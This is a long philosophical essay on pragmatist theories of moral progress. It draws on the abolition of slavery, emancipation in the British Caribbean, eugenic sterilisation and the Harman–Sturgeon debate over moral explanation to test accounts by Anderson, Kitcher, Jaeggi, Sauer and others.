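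American slaveholders were often sincere too. They wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than northern wage workers, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad. According to Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, moral arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to weaken such beliefs in the United States. A planter who thought his slaves were content could apply the rule and conclude that, in their place, he would want a kind master.

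Anderson thinks escapes refuted the claim about happiness. Enslaved people kept fleeing north, but free workers did not go south in large numbers to seek masters. The fugitives were a small share of some four million enslaved people because flight was dangerous and slaveholders punished it savagely, so their number doesn't measure how many wanted to leave. Northern labourers faced no such risks in travelling south. A few free black southerners did petition to become slaves in the 1850s, but this is little evidence that slavery was pleasant, because the law would usually have forced them out of the state and away from enslaved relatives if they had stayed free.

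Opponents of slavery could be biased as well. Anderson's example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who condemned slavery but proposed to end it very gradually. Under his scheme of 1781, a child born to an enslaved mother would have become free at thirty-five. He feared economic collapse and the ruin of the slaveholders. But in an essay nine years later, he demanded equal rights for women at once because their rights were being violated. Anderson infers that he found black people's subjection easier to tolerate than white women's. Her inference is plausible but not certain. The French Revolution had begun between the two essays, and Condorcet may have thought that a slow scheme had a better chance of adoption in 1781.

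Anderson compares the remedy for such biases with a double-blind drug trial. Researchers conceal who gets the drug and who gets the placebo, because people who hope that a drug works tend to see improvement. The result may still be false, but it deserves more confidence than one reached without the precaution. Anderson's main precaution in moral inquiry is what she calls contention, in which people who live under a rule complain about it, demand a different one and disrupt ordinary life until the powerful can no longer ignore them.

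The comparison between contention and blinding is imperfect, because blinding works equally well whether a drug is good or bad, while people can also use disruption to advance a bad cause. In 1834, rioters in New York attacked black churches and the homes of abolitionists. Contention reduces bias when it forces the powerful to notice experience they have been ignoring, and the rioters were trying to keep such experience from being noticed.

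### The British campaign

Quakers had condemned the slave trade for decades before 1787, when a small committee, most of them Quakers, formed in London to abolish it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the war, Britons and Americans had accused each other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after Britain lost, many people there worried about the nation's moral character. This gave more people a reason to listen to the moral case against slavery, though the case itself had not improved much.

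Testimony gave the public new facts. Defenders of the slave trade told Parliament that conditions on the ships were comfortable and that the voyages trained sailors for the navy. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson found from the ships' crew lists that about a fifth of the sailors died. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a boy, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain selling it. Two records give his birthplace as South Carolina, so he may have taken his account of Africa and the Atlantic crossing from other people. But nobody doubts that he had been a slave, and his book was hard to reconcile with the claim that Africans could not be educated.

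HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how petitions flooded Parliament from every part of the country, while a boycott of slave-grown sugar brought together people of different classes and religions. In 1792 alone Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with nearly 400,000 signatures, mostly from people who could not vote. The boycott also gave women, who seldom signed these early petitions, a way to take part. It interrupted a household habit in the way Dewey described, because families that had never thought about sugar now had to decide whether to put it in their tea.

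In the interview, Anderson calls mass organising of this kind very strong evidence that slavery was wrong. Her claim depends on her view of what morality is, though it can sound like the present-consensus standard. She is broadly a contractualist and thinks right and wrong consist in principles that everybody could accept together. If she is right, many people's refusal to accept a rule is evidence against it. But by the same reasoning, the refusal of enslaved people should count for far more than the signatures of petitioners in Manchester, because enslaved people had to live under the rule.

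Enslaved people constantly broke tools, left plantations without permission and ran away, and Anderson treats each act as a declaration that they did not accept slavery. The largest slave revolt in the British colonies began in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831, when tens of thousands of enslaved people stopped work and demanded wages. Soldiers, militiamen and courts killed more than five hundred of them. White colonists then wrecked the chapels of missionaries, who came to Britain and described what they had seen. After that, it was difficult to claim that the enslaved were content.

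People's refusal to accept a rule doesn't by itself prove that the rule is unjust, since burglars refuse to accept the law against burglary. But a burglar wants other people to respect his own property, so he can't easily defend a general rule that permits burglary. The Jamaican rebels, by contrast, were asking for pay, which nearly every free worker in the empire already received.

Moral learning only partly explains why Parliament abolished the slave trade and then slavery. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign in the 1790s, as HistPhil notes. In 1806, abolitionists persuaded Parliament to ban a large part of the trade by presenting the ban as a measure against France. The Act that ended the trade passed in 1807, when there was much less petitioning than in 1792. Petitions returned in force before Parliament voted to end slavery in 1833, but by then an electoral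 reform had also removed many of the planters' allies from the House of Commons. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, treats a social change as evidence of improvement when learning or discovery brings it about. Britain's abolition resulted partly from such learning and partly from a change in who held power.

### What happened after emancipation

Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the emancipation bill in 1833, called emancipation a "mighty experiment". Planters and abolitionists had both predicted its results. Planters said that freed people would not work without compulsion, that the sugar estates would fail and that there would be bloodshed. They often cited Haiti, where enslaved people had won their freedom in a long and terrible war. Most abolitionists predicted a peaceful change, and many added that people would work harder for wages than under the whip, so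 the estates would prosper.

Parliament hedged against the possibility that the planters were right. It paid slaveholders £20 million and the enslaved nothing, and from August 1834 it made most freed people "apprentices" to their former owners. EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that apprenticeship was a second form of compensation. Field workers were to work unpaid until 1840, for up to forty-five hours a week under the Act and forty and a half in Jamaica. Domestic and skilled workers were to be apprentices until 1838. Apprentices protested from the start, and magistrates could send those who resisted to workhouses, where many were flogged or forced to walk on treadmills. After reports of this reached Britain and a new campaign began, the colonial assemblies freed all the apprentices in August 1838.

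Emancipation did not bring the bloodshed that planters had predicted, but their prediction about sugar was more accurate. Jamaica's output in the years after 1838 was about half what it had been in the decade before emancipation. Output rose slightly, however, in Barbados and in Antigua, which had freed everyone in 1834 without apprenticeship. Those islands had little spare land, so most freed people had to keep working for the estates. In Jamaica many could buy or rent plots and grow their own food, and women in particular left the cane fields. The planters were therefore wrong that freed people would be idle but right to fear for the Jamaican estates. The abolitionists who had promised more sugar were wrong about Jamaica.

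These results also changed people's understanding of freedom. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares Jamaica with Haiti and the United States. It argues that in all three countries, freed people contested the terms of their work and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the strength of moral argument alone. Many of those abolitionists had imagined a free worker as somebody who did the same work for a wage. Freed people wanted to choose their hours and employers, and often wanted no employer at all. It is hard to verify what abolitionists would otherwise have set up, and the gains were insecure. When black Jamaicans rebelled at Morant Bay in 1865, after years of worsening poverty, the governor's forces killed more than four hundred people. Still, the freed people's actions showed what they wanted more clearly than discussion in London would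 have.

### LaFollette's change of mind

LaFollette's loss of his racist habits is a smaller case of the same kind. He writes that when black Americans challenged segregation, he at first looked for ways to explain away what he saw and heard. Others around him saw the same events and did not change. He suggests that he was more open to the evidence because he was younger, with less entrenched habits and fewer ready ways of discounting it, and that he had probably already learned to reflect on himself.

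Someone who grew up tolerant and became a racist could also tell a story about events that opened his eyes. LaFollette's story therefore counts as evidence only because of what he learned. He had misjudged the interests and abilities of black people, and then saw things that counted against his beliefs about them. A convert to racism would have to name comparable observations and show that he had not simply stopped listening to the people he had turned against.

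The civil rights movement also changed the behaviour of people who had learned nothing about justice. Anderson describes northern businesses that pressed the southern branches of department stores to desegregate because bad publicity was hurting them. Even when an owner gives in to protect his sales, his Black and white customers then eat at the same lunch counter and can find out for themselves whether anything terrible happens.

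### Is the test circular?

Critics object that people judge the results of a moral experiment by the values they already hold, so the experiment cannot test those values. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle wrote that black people in Jamaica were eating pumpkins while the sugar crop rotted, and he concluded that the law should force them to work. Mill replied a few weeks later that work has no value in itself, and that freed people had no obligation to grow sugar for anyone. Both men knew that output had fallen, but only Carlyle counted this as a failure of emancipation.

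Dewey accepted that people who question one value must rely on others, as the sailors in Neurath's boat stand on some planks while they replace others. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a ditch, sees that the only log across it is narrow, and decides that the lake isn't worth the risk. She would have gone on if she had not cared about injury.

Pragmatists reply that scientific observation has the same structure. An astronomer who tests a theory of planetary motion with a telescope relies on optics to interpret what she sees. The test is still good, because optics does not guarantee that the planet will appear where her theory predicts. A test is viciously circular only if the claim being tested guarantees a positive result. She can also check the telescope separately by pointing it at a distant building and then walking up to it.

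Many moral tests avoid that circularity because they rely on values both sides hold. Slaveholders justified slavery by saying that enslaved people were happy, so escapes counted against them by their own values. Both sides in 1833 wanted to avoid a massacre, so the peaceful transition counted against the planters on either side's view. The bankers who petitioned about forgery and the supporters of hanging both wanted fewer forgeries. When opponents share a value, experience can show that one of them is wrong about how to serve it. Many disputes that look like clashes of ultimate values turn out to depend on such questions.

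The reply is less successful against Carlyle, who disagreed with Mill about whether the result itself was bad, whereas astronomers with rival theories can usually agree on where the planet appeared. A pragmatist's best criticism of Carlyle is that he was a poor observer, since he had never been to the West Indies and made no effort to find out why freed people preferred their own plots to the cane fields. This is a fair criticism of his method, but it assumes that their preferences were evidence about whether emancipation had succeeded. Carlyle would have denied that, and some critics say that Anderson's method takes everyone's equal moral standing for granted.

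Moral experiments also change the people who judge them, because people grow fond of the lives they lead. Dewey saw this and partly welcomed it. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man who has always bought cheap, durable suits considers a stylish one for job interviews, partly because he expects to care more about style once he has a better job. That change seems harmless, but someone who has spent ten years in a strict religious sect may sincerely value everything about it, and her approval could mean either that the life is good or that it has damaged her judgement. An investigator could talk to former members and find out whether current members are free to leave and know what other lives are like. These checks would help, though a sect that treated its members well and taught them to want nothing else might pass all of them.

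Pragmatists can therefore answer the charge that moral tests are always circular. But experience may not settle a dispute between people who share too few values, and comparing moral reactions to observations does not show that those reactions detect moral facts.

### Experimenting on people without their consent

The woman with the stomach ache takes her own risks, and so do the eccentrics whom Mill wanted to protect. Most moral experiments that involve institutions impose risks on people who did not choose them. Parliament kept several hundred thousand people in unpaid labour after 1834 partly to find out whether they could manage freedom, while Antigua's freed people managed it immediately. Even Mill did not choose to take part in the first half of his experiment, since his father decided how to educate him.

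A critic may say that pragmatists make this worse by treating suffering as data, because if people can learn that an institution is unjust only by living under it, somebody must live under it first. Pragmatists do not have to accept that each judgement needs a new trial. Abolitionists did not need to run a trial of slavery, because enslaved people had been explaining for centuries what was wrong with it. People can also reject many bad ideas in imagination. LaFollette borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that we can "let hypotheses die in our stead."

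But imagination is less reliable than trying things out, as Anderson herself insists. People deliberate carefully about their own lives and still regret what they chose. She trusts imagined cases even less. Her example is the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about abortion, in which people grow from seeds that drift in through the window and take root in the carpet. Anderson thinks a society where people reproduced this way would be so different that nobody can say what its morality should be. If she is right, people who rely on imagination to avoid risky experiments will make more mistakes, and others may have to live with those mistakes too.

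Avoiding experiments altogether is not neutral either. Condorcet's caution would have kept people enslaved for decades longer without their consent. Keeping an existing institution also imposes it on people who never accepted it, so requiring everyone's consent before any change would protect whatever institution already existed.

A pragmatist can still treat consent as a rule that experience strongly supports. Doctors adopted strict rules about it in the twentieth century after learning what some researchers had done to prisoners and poor patients. But a pragmatist must be willing to revise that rule, like any other, if enough evidence turns up against it. Many people believe that experimenting on someone against her will wrongs her whatever anyone learns from it, so they find a rule that depends on its record too weak. Dewey would probably answer that no rule has a better foundation than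 a long record of what happens when people break it. His method does at least favour small, easily reversed trials that the people at risk have asked for and that stop when they object. Apprenticeship in Jamaica did not meet that last condition, since it continued for four years after apprentices objected in August 1834.

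## What makes a change in moral opinion progress?

Experience can lead a society to change its moral opinions, but such a change is not always progress, since people have also learned from experience how to do terrible things more efficiently. Anyone who calls a change progress has to say what makes the later opinion better than the earlier one. Philosophers of science face a similar question about theories. Their two main answers are that later theories are closer to the truth and that they solve more problems, and both answers have moral counterparts.

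### Two accounts of scientific progress

It is hard to define what makes one theory closer to the truth than another. In 1963 Karl Popper proposed that a new theory is closer to the truth than an old one if it keeps all the old theory's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a truth or loses a falsehood. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently showed that, on this definition, a theory containing any mistake can never be closer to the truth than another theory. If the new theory contains a mistake and implies a truth that the old theory missed, it also implies the statement that joins the two with "and", which is false and does not follow from the old theory. Every gain in truth therefore adds a falsehood, and a similar argument shows that the new theory cannot lose a falsehood without losing a truth. Nearly all scientific theories contain mistakes, so Popper's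 definition could hardly ever rank them. Philosophers have since proposed better definitions but have not agreed on one.

Thomas Kuhn suggested in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science could progress without heading towards a goal, and compared its history to Darwinian evolution, in which species adapt to their surroundings without a goal. Larry Laudan developed a problem-solving account in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), assessing a theory by weighing the number and importance of the problems it solves against those of the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. This doesn't require an estimate of the theory's distance from the truth, but someone still has to judge which problems are important, because a new theory can lose solutions as well as gain them. Kuhn's example of such a loss involves phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists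 thought escaped from things when they burned. These chemists could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry was better in most other ways but had no explanation for the resemblance.

A moral realist can say that abolishing slavery was progress because people gave up a false belief about how they may treat others. The moral counterpart of Laudan's account is problem-solving progress, which is measured by the difficulties people have overcome, not by distance from a fixed goal. On that account, abolition was progress because it ended many of the terrible difficulties that slavery caused. But slaveholders had difficulties too. Enslaved people kept escaping to the northern states, and in 1850 Congress tried to solve that problem with a law requiring northerners to help return them. Defenders of problem-solving progress have to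 explain why this law was not an example of it.

### Kitcher's social technology

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science who later turned to ethics, distinguishes progress towards a goal from progress away from a problem. A driver heading for Rome makes progress by getting closer to it. Doctors make progress when they learn to treat an infection, even if they don't know what perfect health would be. Kitcher thinks moral progress, like medical progress, is progress away from problems. Solutions create new problems, so what people should do next depends partly on what they have already done.

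*The Ethical Project* (2011) supports this view with a conjecture about how ethics began. Early humans had some psychological altruism, a disposition to adjust their desires to other people's. This let them live in groups, but they often failed to act on it and kept food for themselves or started fights, which Kitcher calls altruism failures. He suggests that at least fifty thousand years ago, small bands began to discuss sharing and violence on roughly equal terms and to agree on rules. He therefore describes ethics as a social technology whose original function was to remedy altruism failures. It acquired further functions as people developed institutions and more ambitious ideas of a good life.

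Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, set out the two kinds of progress that Kitcher defines. A change is locally progressive if it makes ethics better at fulfilling the functions it has at that stage. A change is globally progressive if it introduces something that would survive any further series of locally progressive changes. Kitcher defines moral truths as the judgements that survive in this way, which reverses the realist's definition of progress in terms of truth. He expects some rule against lying to last, for example, because people will need one for as long as they communicate. He thinks that only vague core themes of this sort are likely to be permanent, and that different traditions may improve in different ways beyond them.

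Kitcher also rejects what he calls the discovery view, on which reformers find moral truths that already existed. One of his cases is John Woolman, a young Quaker clerk in New Jersey in the 1740s, whose employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but felt uneasy and told his employer that slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. He later spent years persuading other Quakers to give up slaveholding. Thousands of his contemporaries did similar business without unease, and Kitcher sees no plausible account of how Woolman could have perceived a moral fact that they missed. Kitcher instead credits the progress to the conversations Woolman started.

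In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher describes an ideal for such conversations, which *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) compares to a well-run meeting. Somebody who wants relief from a situation puts it on the agenda. If the others agree that it is urgent, they propose remedies and try them, and they close the matter when everyone affected would endorse the result. Kitcher requires that everybody whom the decision might affect takes part, that they have the best available information, and that they treat one another with sympathy and as equals. Actual meetings fall short, but people can use the ideal to criticise them, and someone deliberating alone can try to imagine how the conversation would go.

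These conditions explain what was wrong with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Congress solved the slaveholders' problem without hearing the fugitives, who would never have endorsed the solution.

Amanda Roth's "Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving" (2012) defends a related view that owes more to Dewey. Roth measures progress by whether people resolve the moral problems they face, so her account does not depend on a conjecture about prehistory. For example, before activists at Cornell University popularised the term "sexual harassment" in 1975, many women who left jobs because of a supervisor's advances had no accepted way to describe what had happened. Describing the problem was part of resolving it, and people could see the improvement without knowing what a perfect workplace would look like. But an employer can also stop complaints by dismissing the women who make them. A problem-resolving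 account must therefore distinguish resolving a problem from silencing the people who have it, and Kitcher's conditions are one way to do so.

### When nobody complains

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* asks whether a moral change could count as progress solely because it followed the right procedure. It adapts John Rawls's distinction between three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the procedure reliably produces equal shares, which we can check by measuring them. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty but sometimes fails. With a series of fair bets, there is no separate test of the result, and whatever distribution results is fair because the betting was fair. The paper reads Kitcher as treating moral progress like the bets.

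This reading has difficulty with people who have accepted an unjust position. Kitcher worries that women in a patriarchal society may not protest, and that sympathetic men may then conclude that nothing is wrong. He calls this false consciousness and recommends that societies periodically review which ways of life they reserve for certain groups, even if nobody has complained. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* objects that he has no reason to recommend this. If there is no standard outside the procedure, and nobody raises a problem within it, then there is no problem. Kitcher could point out that the women acquired their beliefs under male authority, but people can acquire a belief in bad conditions and still endorse it in good ones. The paper concludes that he must either appeal to an outside standard or accept that nobody has a duty to make moral progress until someone complains.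 It suggests he could accept the second option, because people nearly always learn that something is morally wrong by being told.

Completely silent groups are rarer than the objection suggests. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, points out that the practices people cite as proof of radical moral disagreement, such as slavery and human sacrifice, usually had the approval of only a small elite. But some victims can't complain, such as the unwanted babies whom parents abandoned. Somebody else had to decide that their deaths were a problem.

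The paper's other objection is about why moral progress matters. If ethics began as a way to avoid quarrels with neighbours, its success seems to be a convenience. Kitcher replies that if ethics has any real authority, it must come from its function in human life. The paper answers that this confuses the reason people developed moral rules with what they are trying to do when they think morally. Abolitionists were trying to end a wrong, and few of them would have agreed that their aim was greater social harmony. The paper suggests that morality might matter in itself as a joint project, much as money and marriage are real because people take part in them. But slavery also existed because people took part in it, so participation alone can't show which joint projects are worth having.

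### A changing environment

Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that Kitcher's long series of improvements would converge. Physicists can expect their theories to converge because the laws of nature presumably stay the same, but the conditions in which people need moral rules change. If cheap energy ended all scarcity, altruism failures would hardly matter. Rules about sharing would then have no function and might disappear, though most people would say they were still right. If two people had only enough food for one, sharing it equally would kill them both. If conditions keep changing, moral rules might cycle or never show any pattern.

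Kitcher could reply that a rule can include its own conditions. "Share equally when there is enough to keep everybody alive" holds in both famine and abundance, just as "water boils at 100°C at sea level" remains true on a mountain. That would save some rules, but people can't list in advance all the conditions they will need. *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism* (Rottschaefer, 2012) reports that Kitcher concedes nobody can judge whether global progress has occurred and denies that ethical practice needs such judgements. Kitcher can still call abolition locally progressive. But he defines moral truth by what would last, so he can be no more confident that "slavery is wrong" is true than that it would survive an endless series of future changes.

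Braddock and Rosenberg also think his history starts too late. Long before the date he proposes, people needed norms of truth-telling for language to develop, and norms of cooperation to share childcare and pass on how to make complex tools. If so, ethics had several early functions, and a change could serve one at the expense of another.

### Can realists explain reformers?

Realists can use parts of Kitcher's account to answer his challenge about Woolman. Kitcher thinks Mary Wollstonecraft was justified in calling for women's emancipation because her sensitivity to women's frustrated ambitions was likely to lead to progress. Braddock and Rosenberg reply that if empathy can lead reliably to progress, a realist may say that it also leads reliably to moral truths, provided these truths rest on human interests. On this view, Woolman could detect moral truths without a special faculty, by noticing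 that enslaved people suffered and finding that his opponents' arguments did not outweigh the suffering.

Rottschaefer goes further and argues that Kitcher's account needs moral facts to explain why it works. He draws on research into how children learn moral norms. Since the 1950s, researchers have found that children are most likely to adopt a norm as their own when their parents respond to misbehaviour mainly by explaining how it has hurt somebody, rather than by making threats or withdrawing affection. In Rottschaefer's example, a girl, Sonia, hits her baby brother, and her mother points out how distressed he is. His distress then helps to cause Sonia's belief that hitting him is wrong. On this view, Woolman's unease was a response to a real harm that people around him had learned to overlook.

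The studies are weaker evidence than Rottschaefer suggests, partly because parents may explain more to children who already listen. Kitcher also accepts that suffering is real and that people respond to it, but he doubts that wrongness is a further fact that explains anything. Sonia could learn through empathy that her brother is hurt without learning that hurting him is wrong, and Rottschaefer himself says that moral emotions give only fallible data, which people need some theory to interpret. Realists can therefore explain reformers about as well as Kitcher can, but they have not shown that his explanation needs their moral facts.

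Empathy also leaves open whose suffering should count. A planter who sympathised with neighbours ruined by abolition was responding to real distress as well.

### Whose claims count?

Anderson and Kitcher both try to judge a moral change by how people brought it about, to avoid assuming the values they are defending. Blunden and Lane argue in *Vindicating universalism* (2025) that both accounts still assume moral universalism, roughly the principle that everyone's claims count whatever group they belong to. Kitcher's condition that people treat one another as equals nearly states this principle. Anderson discounts the slaveholders' judgement because they ignored what enslaved people experienced, but this is a moral failing only if that experience mattered. An aristocrat who thinks peasants matter less could consider it good method to leave them out.

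Anderson could answer that excluding peasants makes for bad inquiry on anybody's view, because they know things about hunger and taxes that aristocrats don't. This is a good reason to hear peasants as witnesses, but not to give them an equal say in what to do about the taxes.

Blunden and Lane try to support universalism with a pragmatic genealogy, which explains a norm by the need it serves. They argue that universal norms help large groups of strangers to cooperate, and that these norms work best when people follow them for their own sake. A trader who is honest only when it pays will cheat a stranger he never expects to meet again, so everybody gains if traders think that cheating is wrong. A pragmatist can accept this argument because it supports a norm by what the norm does. But the United States in 1850 was a large commercial society whose citizens traded successfully with strangers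 while holding more than three million people in slavery. The need for cooperation gives people a reason to extend equal treatment to those whose willing cooperation they need, but the genealogy has more difficulty supporting equal treatment for people who can be forced to work.

### Judging the process or the result

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi also judges moral change by the process behind it, because she wants to criticise societies without ranking them against a single ideal. Europeans often used talk of progress to justify conquering people they considered backward. In *Progress and Regression* (2025), she defines progress as a "self-enriching experiential learning process" in which people solve problems and come to understand them better. A society regresses when it stops learning and shuts out unwelcome experience.

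Sauer replies that such learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. The officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews were applying what they had learned to something they regarded as a problem. Legislators who allowed same-sex couples to marry may not have improved anyone's ability to solve problems, since they only opened an existing institution to people the law had excluded for no good reason. Jaeggi could answer that the Wannsee officials learned nothing in her sense, because they shut out the experience of their victims. That is true, but she can treat it as a failure of learning only if the victims' experience should have counted, so she needs universalism as well.

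Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises the same difficulty with a less extreme case. Many supporters of the American and German far right say they learned from experience that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he would attribute this to their factual mistakes and their values, not to the way they learned.

Sauer would judge the results directly. He thinks we can call a fall in infant mortality progress simply because it is bad when children die. He thinks people hesitate to do this because they fear condescending to other societies, and he argues that judging a society does not license anyone to invade it. He suggests comparing an old practice with a new one by asking which people prefer after trying both, and says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and then wanted it back. France is an awkward case for him because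 it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and in 1802 Napoleon sent troops who restored it in Guadeloupe. Sauer can reply that freed people there fought the troops, and that they were the ones who had tried both conditions. The reply is fair, but it again depends on whose preferences count.

Fuerstein prefers to be open about these commitments, as Dewey was. He says Dewey measured progress by the growth of "deep satisfaction", the contentment people feel with their society when they are well informed, have thought about it and sympathise with one another. By this measure, a society that subordinates women is worse off than one that does not, because its women would express serious frustration if they could discuss their lives freely and as equals. Fuerstein accepts that this will usually put Sweden ahead of Pakistan, and that such rankings tend to favour the West. Only one of the top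 ten countries on the United Nations index of gender inequality is non-Western. He calls this "weak hegemony", meaning a ranking without the violence and theft that used to accompany it, and thinks any theory that can condemn sexism at home will produce the same result.

Women in Pakistan have marched every year since 2018 against the inequalities that Fuerstein has in mind, though I'm sure many Pakistanis would dispute the details. "Hegemony" is an odd name for a judgement that these women make themselves. Their marches are also better evidence of frustration than an outsider's prediction of what they would say in ideal conditions.

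### Eugenic sterilisation

Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the population's inherited qualities by controlling who had children, and many educated people considered this good science and humane reform. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. About thirty American states eventually had such laws, under which doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people. Supporters included university presidents, feminists and leading biologists. Sweden's Social Democratic government introduced a sterilisation law in 1934.

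Virginia chose Carrie Buck to test its sterilization law in court. When she became pregnant at seventeen, her foster parents sent her to an institution for the "feebleminded." She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already a patient there, and a social worker testified that Carrie's baby did not look quite normal. In 1927 the Supreme Court approved the sterilization by eight votes to one. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the Court's opinion that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." Holmes had discussed philosophy with Peirce and James as a young man, and scholars often count him as a pragmatist.

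A realist can now say that the sterilisation laws took people further from the moral truth. In 1927 both sides could claim to have the moral truth, and nobody could measure how far either was from it. But critics could check the scientific claims. Many eugenicists thought that feeblemindedness came from a single recessive gene, so only people with two copies of the harmful version had the condition. If one person in a hundred has such a condition and people choose partners without regard to it, nine-tenths of the harmful copies are in healthy people who carry only one. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful, here 0.1. If nobody with the condition has children, that share falls to *q*/(1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. It would take about 22 generations to reduce the condition from one person in a hundred to one in a thousand, and 90 to reach one in ten thousand.

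The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, replied that the gain in the first generation was still worth having, and the formula does predict a fall of about 17 per cent. Even this estimate was too high, because feeblemindedness was not a single inherited condition, as some geneticists were already saying. But better genetics could show only that sterilisation would achieve little, not that sterilising people by force would have been wrong if it had worked.

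A simple count of problems solved would have favoured the sterilisation laws, because institutions were crowded and superintendents could discharge women once doctors had sterilised them. Laudan's method would also subtract the problems the operations caused, but officials gave little weight to the patients' loss of children, since they did not want the patients to have any. On Roth's account, a critic could have said that the officials had solved their own problem by creating a worse one for the patients.

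Both sides could have appealed to Kitcher's idea of an altruism failure. Holmes argued that because the nation sometimes asks its best citizens to give their lives, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who already drained its strength. Supporters also described sterilisation as kindness to children who would otherwise grow up in misery. A critic could answer that doctors who ignored Buck's wishes were committing an altruism failure themselves. Strictly speaking, nobody can establish even now whether the laws were globally progressive.

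With Kitcher's conditions for deliberation, the critic could have said much more in 1927. Buck's lawyer was a friend of the institution's supporters and called no witnesses for her. The court was also badly informed, since her school records showed that she had been an adequate pupil. Her sister Doris had even less chance to object, because the doctors who sterilised her in 1928 told her they were operating for appendicitis. She spent years wondering why she could not have a baby. Anderson's test gives a similar result, because the people who judged the policy a success were not the ones sterilised under it.

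Supporters would have answered that feebleminded people could not take part in such discussions, and that somebody had to speak for future generations. Anyone could easily have checked the first claim in Buck's case by talking to her. The second is harder for Kitcher, because people who do not yet exist can't take part in any discussion, and eugenicists claimed to represent them. A critic in 1927 could therefore have used his conditions to show that the decision lacked warrant, but not to show what an ideal conversation would have decided. Saying that it would have rejected sterilisation was a prediction, though a very plausible one.

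It also mattered that Buck's claims should count equally with other people's, which many eugenicists denied. Blunden and Lane's defence of universalism would not have helped her much, since Americans who were strangers to each other could keep trading whether or not the state sterilised patients in institutions.

Supporters could easily have used Jaeggi's criterion to defend the laws. They learned from experience throughout the period, drafting more careful laws, including Virginia's, after state courts struck down several early ones, and they could describe opposition as a refusal to face the facts of heredity. Fuerstein's measure might also have seemed to favour the laws to a reader who looked only at reported satisfaction. In 1929 E. S. Gosney and Paul Popenoe, who campaigned for sterilisation in California, reported that most of the patients who answered their inquiries were satisfied.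 Such answers meant little when campaigners were asking the questions and institutions held so much power over patients' lives. A critic could have rejected the survey at the time, because deep satisfaction requires that people be well informed and able to speak as equals.

People in 1927 could make Sauer's direct judgement without a survey, and some did say that it was wrong to cut open Carrie Buck, a healthy young woman, against her will to stop her having children. But Holmes also judged the results directly, and thought them good. Many of the firmest opponents of sterilisation were Catholics who believed in a fixed moral law of the sort pragmatists reject. The court's only dissenter, Pierce Butler, was a Catholic, though he gave no reasons. Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, in an encyclical that also condemned contraception, so even people who think he was right about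 eugenic sterilisation may doubt that he had a reliable way of telling moral progress from moral decline.

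## Do moral opinions converge as scientific opinions do?

Hardly anyone now defends the sterilisation laws that eight Supreme Court justices approved in 1927. When scientists agree after a long dispute, as geologists did about drifting continents in the 1960s, people usually take it as a sign that the scientists have found something out. Ethical pragmatists would like to say the same about moral agreement. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and Bernard Williams argued that they can't, because nobody needs moral facts to explain why people hold the moral opinions they do. Researchers have used surveys to find out whether moral opinions are converging, meaning that different people or societies are moving towards the same ones, and to look for the causes, though surveys can't settle the philosophical dispute.

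### Harman and the burning cat

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman imagined someone who rounds a corner and sees a gang of youths pour petrol over a cat and set fire to it. She sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. He compared her to a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgements depend on what the observer has already learned, since someone who knew no physics would see only a streak of mist.

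Harman thought the two judgements have different explanations. The physicist thought a proton had gone by because a proton did go by and left a trail. We need only the burning cat, the bystander's upbringing and her feelings about animals to explain why she thought the youths were doing wrong. Harman argued that saying burning the cat really was wrong adds nothing to this explanation. If so, her reaction is evidence about her and not about right and wrong. He could say the same about Dewey's evidence. Complaints about a new law show that people object to it, but only someone who already thinks their objections matter will conclude that the law is bad.

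Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people routinely explain events by moral facts, and that many of these explanations are good. One example is about the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846. The historian Bernard DeVoto described how a naval officer, Selim Woodworth, took charge of a rescue effort and then did very little, and concluded that Woodworth was "just no damned good". If DeVoto was right, Woodworth's bad character helps to explain why he did so little. Sturgeon also considered the claim that strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did partly because slavery in British and French America was much worse than earlier forms.

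Harman could answer that the whippings and the sale of children explain the opposition by themselves. Sturgeon tested whether a fact matters to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. For burning the cat not to have been wrong, something else about the scene would have had to be different, for instance if the cat had been a stuffed toy. The bystander would then not have thought it wrong, so her opinion depends on the wrongness. If we keep the scene as it was and imagine that cruelty is fine, she will still be horrified. But Sturgeon pointed out that we are then imagining that our moral beliefs are completely mistaken. If our physics were just as mistaken and there were no protons, the physicist would still look at the trail and think a proton had made it.

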